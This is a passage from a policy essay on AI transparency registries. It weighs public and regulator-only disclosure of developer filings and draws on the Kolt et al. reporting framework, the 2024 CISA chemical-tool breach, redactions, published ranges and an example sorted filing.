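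IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, but the same caution applies. IBM wasn't competing for the most capable model, so its training methods may have been less valuable to rivals than OpenAI's or Google's. The most open companies also mainly sell to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that buyers who can't see how a company trained its model have to judge the model largely by its performance.

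A higher score isn't always better for safety. Under one indicator, companies earn a point for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their risk tests. That is a good rule for tests of bias against older job applicants, but a company that withholds the prompts for a biological weapons test may lose a point for behaving responsibly. Another indicator covers whether the company discloses how it prevents theft of its model weights, which implies that the researchers think some description of security is safe to publish.

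### When officials are the only readers

Whether officials will examine a filing well enough depends on the office that receives it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, including Hadfield and researchers from Google DeepMind, lists four things a government body needs before it receives sensitive reports. It must be able to protect the information, understand it and act on it, and it must be independent enough to do so impartially. According to the paper, governments still have to develop this combination, which will take time and skilled staff.

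Checking the reports is harder than reading them. If 30 developers each filed 200 pages twice a year, the 36 people in the European Commission's model evaluation unit could read all 12,000 pages at about 333 each. But to find out whether a biological test was too easy, someone has to know the biology and may have to run the test again. An office without those skills could receive a bad report and do nothing, and nobody outside would know that it had missed the problem.

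Officials may also have reasons not to act. Their government might be a customer of the developer, or might want domestic companies to beat foreign ones. If an office ignores a serious warning in a public filing, a newspaper or an opposition politician can ask why. Keeping the filing secret protects the office from those questions, as well as protecting the company.

Publication also brings in readers who know things that officials don't. Suppose a company reports that an independent team tested its model for six weeks, when the team had access for only three days. Members of that team would notice the lie in a public report, but they might never see a confidential one. The same is true of the company's own engineers, so a whistleblower channel works better if they can read what their employer has claimed.

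WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a review in which Future of Life Institute evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. No company received more than a C+. The Institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades aren't neutral, and an outside review can miss good work that a company does in private. But readers can compare the old and new commitments themselves, which they couldn't do if either were secret.

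Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that private disclosure alone can't create public trust or accountability. That argument is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out using private disclosure to supplement public documents. Hadfield would agree, since she treats the state's need to know and public transparency as separate goals.

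The best argument for showing some information only to regulators is that companies may be more honest with them. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously, and that incident reports could damage a developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. A company might tell a regulator about an accident that nearly happened but would be unlikely to want to tell its customers. The argument is strong for such near misses, which outsiders often have no other way to discover, but weaker where the law requires testing.

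### A closed registry as a target

An intrusion in January 2024 cast doubt on the claim that a government can keep the information safe. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an online tool in which chemical plants described their stocks of dangerous chemicals and how they protected them. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, an intruder broke into a device connected to the tool and returned several times over two days.

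The tool held much the same kinds of information as a detailed AI registry would. Plants had reported which chemicals they kept, how much and in what containers. They had also filed assessments of their vulnerabilities and descriptions of their locks, fences and alarms. They had submitted personal details of people who wanted access to restricted areas, so that the government could check those people for links to terrorism.

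CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied any data or got beyond the first device. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, so the breach partly shows that good precautions work. But CISA couldn't rule out that the intruder had seen some of the files. SecurityWeek reported that the breach might affect more than 100,000 people, and that it came days after CISA had warned others about the same flaw. If the agency that advises the country on cybersecurity can be breached, a new AI office with a few dozen staff should expect attempts too.

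CISA (2024) did not write to the plants until 20 June, nearly five months after the intrusion. It had never collected addresses for the people who had undergone the terrorism checks, so it asked the plants to tell them. The files included checks from as far back as 2015. CISA still held them at the time of the break-in, six months after Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023.

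A detailed AI registry would concentrate sensitive information in one place, as the Commerce Department's reports would have. Restricting access to regulators is therefore risky even if no official ever leaks anything. That isn't a reason to publish everything, but the office should collect sensitive details only if it will use them.

Officials can also read a document without keeping it. The auditors in Illinois may have to examine unredacted files on the company's premises, and the EU leaves most technical documentation with developers until someone asks for it. A registry could do the same with its most dangerous material. An official would visit the company, read the questions and answers from a biological test, and record only that the file existed and whether the test seemed adequate. Comparing companies would take longer, but anyone who broke into the registry would find very little.

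### Redactions, ranges and delays

Most filings can be partly public. The simplest compromise is to allow redactions but require a justification for them, as California does. However, readers can't judge the justification without seeing the redacted passage.

A 1986 American law on hazardous chemicals handles this better. A company that wants to hide the name of a chemical must explain why to the Environmental Protection Agency and still disclose the general class of substance. Anyone may ask the agency to review the claim. A doctor treating someone exposed to the chemical can obtain its name, usually after promising to keep it confidential. An AI law could likewise require companies to send the full text of a redacted passage to a regulator, who would publish it if the reason for the redaction was poor.

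A registry can publish ranges instead of exact figures. REACH normally keeps a company's exact tonnage secret but publishes whether the total registered for a substance is between 1 and 10 tonnes, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or above that. The public learns roughly how common the substance is without rivals learning much about any one factory's output.

Ranges also stop readers from combining harmless-looking numbers to calculate a secret one. If a developer published that it used 2.4 × 10^26 operations and 2 × 10^13 tokens, anyone could use the rule of six to calculate that the model has about 2 × 10^12 parameters. If it instead published that compute was between 10^26 and 10^27 and tokens between 10^13 and 10^14, the parameter count could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^11 to 1.7 × 10^13, a hundredfold range. A range should begin or end at a legal threshold, so that readers can still tell which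 duties apply.

Delaying publication works for information that becomes less sensitive with time. If frontier training compute grows tenfold every 20 months, rivals can learn little about a company's current plans from a two-year-old figure. A description of a safeguard weakness is also much safer to publish after the company has fixed the weakness. Delay doesn't help with information that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon.

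Officials can publish totals instead of individual reports, but with so few developers the totals may reveal what one company reported. Suppose five companies report 12 serious security failures between them. If four of the companies have publicly admitted to nine of those failures, anyone can work out that the fifth had three. Aviation has less of a problem with this. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes names before publishing the reports, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a description of a bad landing rarely identifies one, but a description of an unusual accident at a frontier AI laboratory would probably identify the company.

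### Different reports for different readers

Another solution is to open the sensitive parts of a filing to selected outsiders. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social media and other online platforms, lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest platforms. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and suggest another way to provide the data, but the regulator decides.

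A similar rule for AI could let a university biologist examine the questions used in a weapons test. The choice of researchers would matter a great deal, because many AI safety specialists have worked for the developers or received money from them. The researchers would also need the right to publish their conclusions after a security check. Otherwise, a few more people could read the closed file, but the public would be no better informed.

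Kolt and colleagues propose sending different reports to different recipients. Only the government would learn about a model's design, its training data and planned training runs. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, reports of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would have to contribute its own reports to receive those of other companies. Within government, a biological finding could go to the agency that deals with biosecurity and a hacking method to the one that deals with cyberattacks.

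Suppose a developer discovers that its model can help with a dangerous biological task. Under this scheme, it would tell the government, the other participating developers and a group of biologists, but wouldn't say how it had trained the model. The other developers could then test their own models for the same ability. Hadfield's registry would give officials the information to arrange such tests, but under this scheme the developer would warn the others without waiting for officials to act.

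The scheme shares dangerous findings more widely than commercial ones because rivals and biologists can help defend against a danger but do not need to know a company's training methods. As a result, more people hold the most hazardous information, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that recipients might misuse it or attackers might intercept it. They also admit that the two categories overlap. For example, a method for making a model refuse dangerous requests is a safeguard, but it may also be a valuable trade secret. Because their framework gives nothing directly to the public, it needs separate public reports alongside it.

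American rules for chemical plants let the public see some dangerous information. A 1990 law required plants with large stocks of hazardous chemicals to estimate how far a worst-case release could spread and how many people lived within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put the estimates on the internet. The FBI and others feared that terrorists would search them for the plants where an attack would kill the most people, and Congress blocked the plan in August 1999.

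Congress left the files partly open. Under rules issued in 2000, anyone with identification can visit a federal reading room and see the estimates for up to ten plants a month, plus any plants in the area where they live or work. Visitors may take notes but not make copies. About 15,000 plants had filed, so at ten a month one visitor would need 125 years to see them all. The limit makes it hard to search for the deadliest target but lets residents find out about nearby plants. It doesn't stop someone who has already chosen a plant, and having to visit in person discourages honest readers who live far from a reading room.

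A monthly limit would do little for a registry of frontier developers, because a visitor could read every company's file within a couple of months. The ban on copies would be more useful, because a journalist could read a full safety report and write about what was wrong with it without putting hundreds of pages of detail online.

### One filing, sorted

Suppose a developer of a hosted chatbot files the six entries below. Each goes to the widest group that can read it without serious danger to others or needless damage to the company.

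| Field | What the developer files | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A listed group owns 80% and two founders own the rest | Public |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^26 operations | Summarised: the public sees "between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26" |
| Data sources | Every dataset, supplier and website, with the share that each provided | Summarised: the public sees the largest sources and can search for a particular website |
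| Biological test result | The model gave significant help to people with basic training; full questions, answers and marks | Summarised: the public sees the outcome, the kind and size of test, who ran it and what the developer did next |
| Known safeguard weakness | One way around the model's refusals still works | Regulator-only until the developer repairs it |
| Weight security | Access controls, staff with access, and faults found by an outside tester | Regulator-only, apart from the tester's name and the date of the test |

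The owner's name is the easiest item to justify publishing, because it hardly helps an attacker and someone harmed by the model needs to know whom to sue. The founders' home addresses have no such use and should stay out of the registry altogether.

The exact compute figure is a modest trade secret, but a range is enough to show that the model is above the 10^26 threshold. The registry could publish the exact figure after two years. For data sources, the valuable secret is how much of each source the developer used and how it filtered them. A tool that lets people search the sources for a website wouldn't reveal either. The developer may dislike the tool because it could lead to a copyright claim, but avoiding a justified claim isn't a good reason for secrecy.

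The biological result is the hardest case because a public statement that the model gave significant help could attract people who want that help. But customers and other developers need to know about the problem and whether the developer responded with stronger safeguards or released the model without them. The public summary should leave out the subject of each question and where the model did best. Officials with biological training would read the full results, preferably at the developer's offices, and could bring in vetted outside experts.

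Developers should report a working way around a model's safeguards only to the regulator, because publishing it would immediately help attackers and be of almost no use to ordinary readers. But secrecy also removes the public pressure to fix the weakness. The registry could therefore publish how many serious weaknesses each developer has left open for more than 90 days, without describing them. Attackers already assume that such weaknesses exist, so they would learn little from the number.

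Details of how a developer secures its model weights should stay confidential for as long as it uses the same security system. Publishing the name of the security tester and the date of the test lets outsiders ask whether the tester is competent and independent, and notice if nobody has checked for three years. Publishing the tester's list of faults would help only a thief, and the regulator may not need to keep a copy once the developer has corrected them.

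Some of these answers would change if the developer planned to publish the weights. Officials would need the biological result and the safeguard weakness well before release. A repair might not make the weakness safe to describe, because people would keep using old copies. The method should stay confidential as long as those copies are in use, but companies that host them would need a private warning so they could add their own filters.
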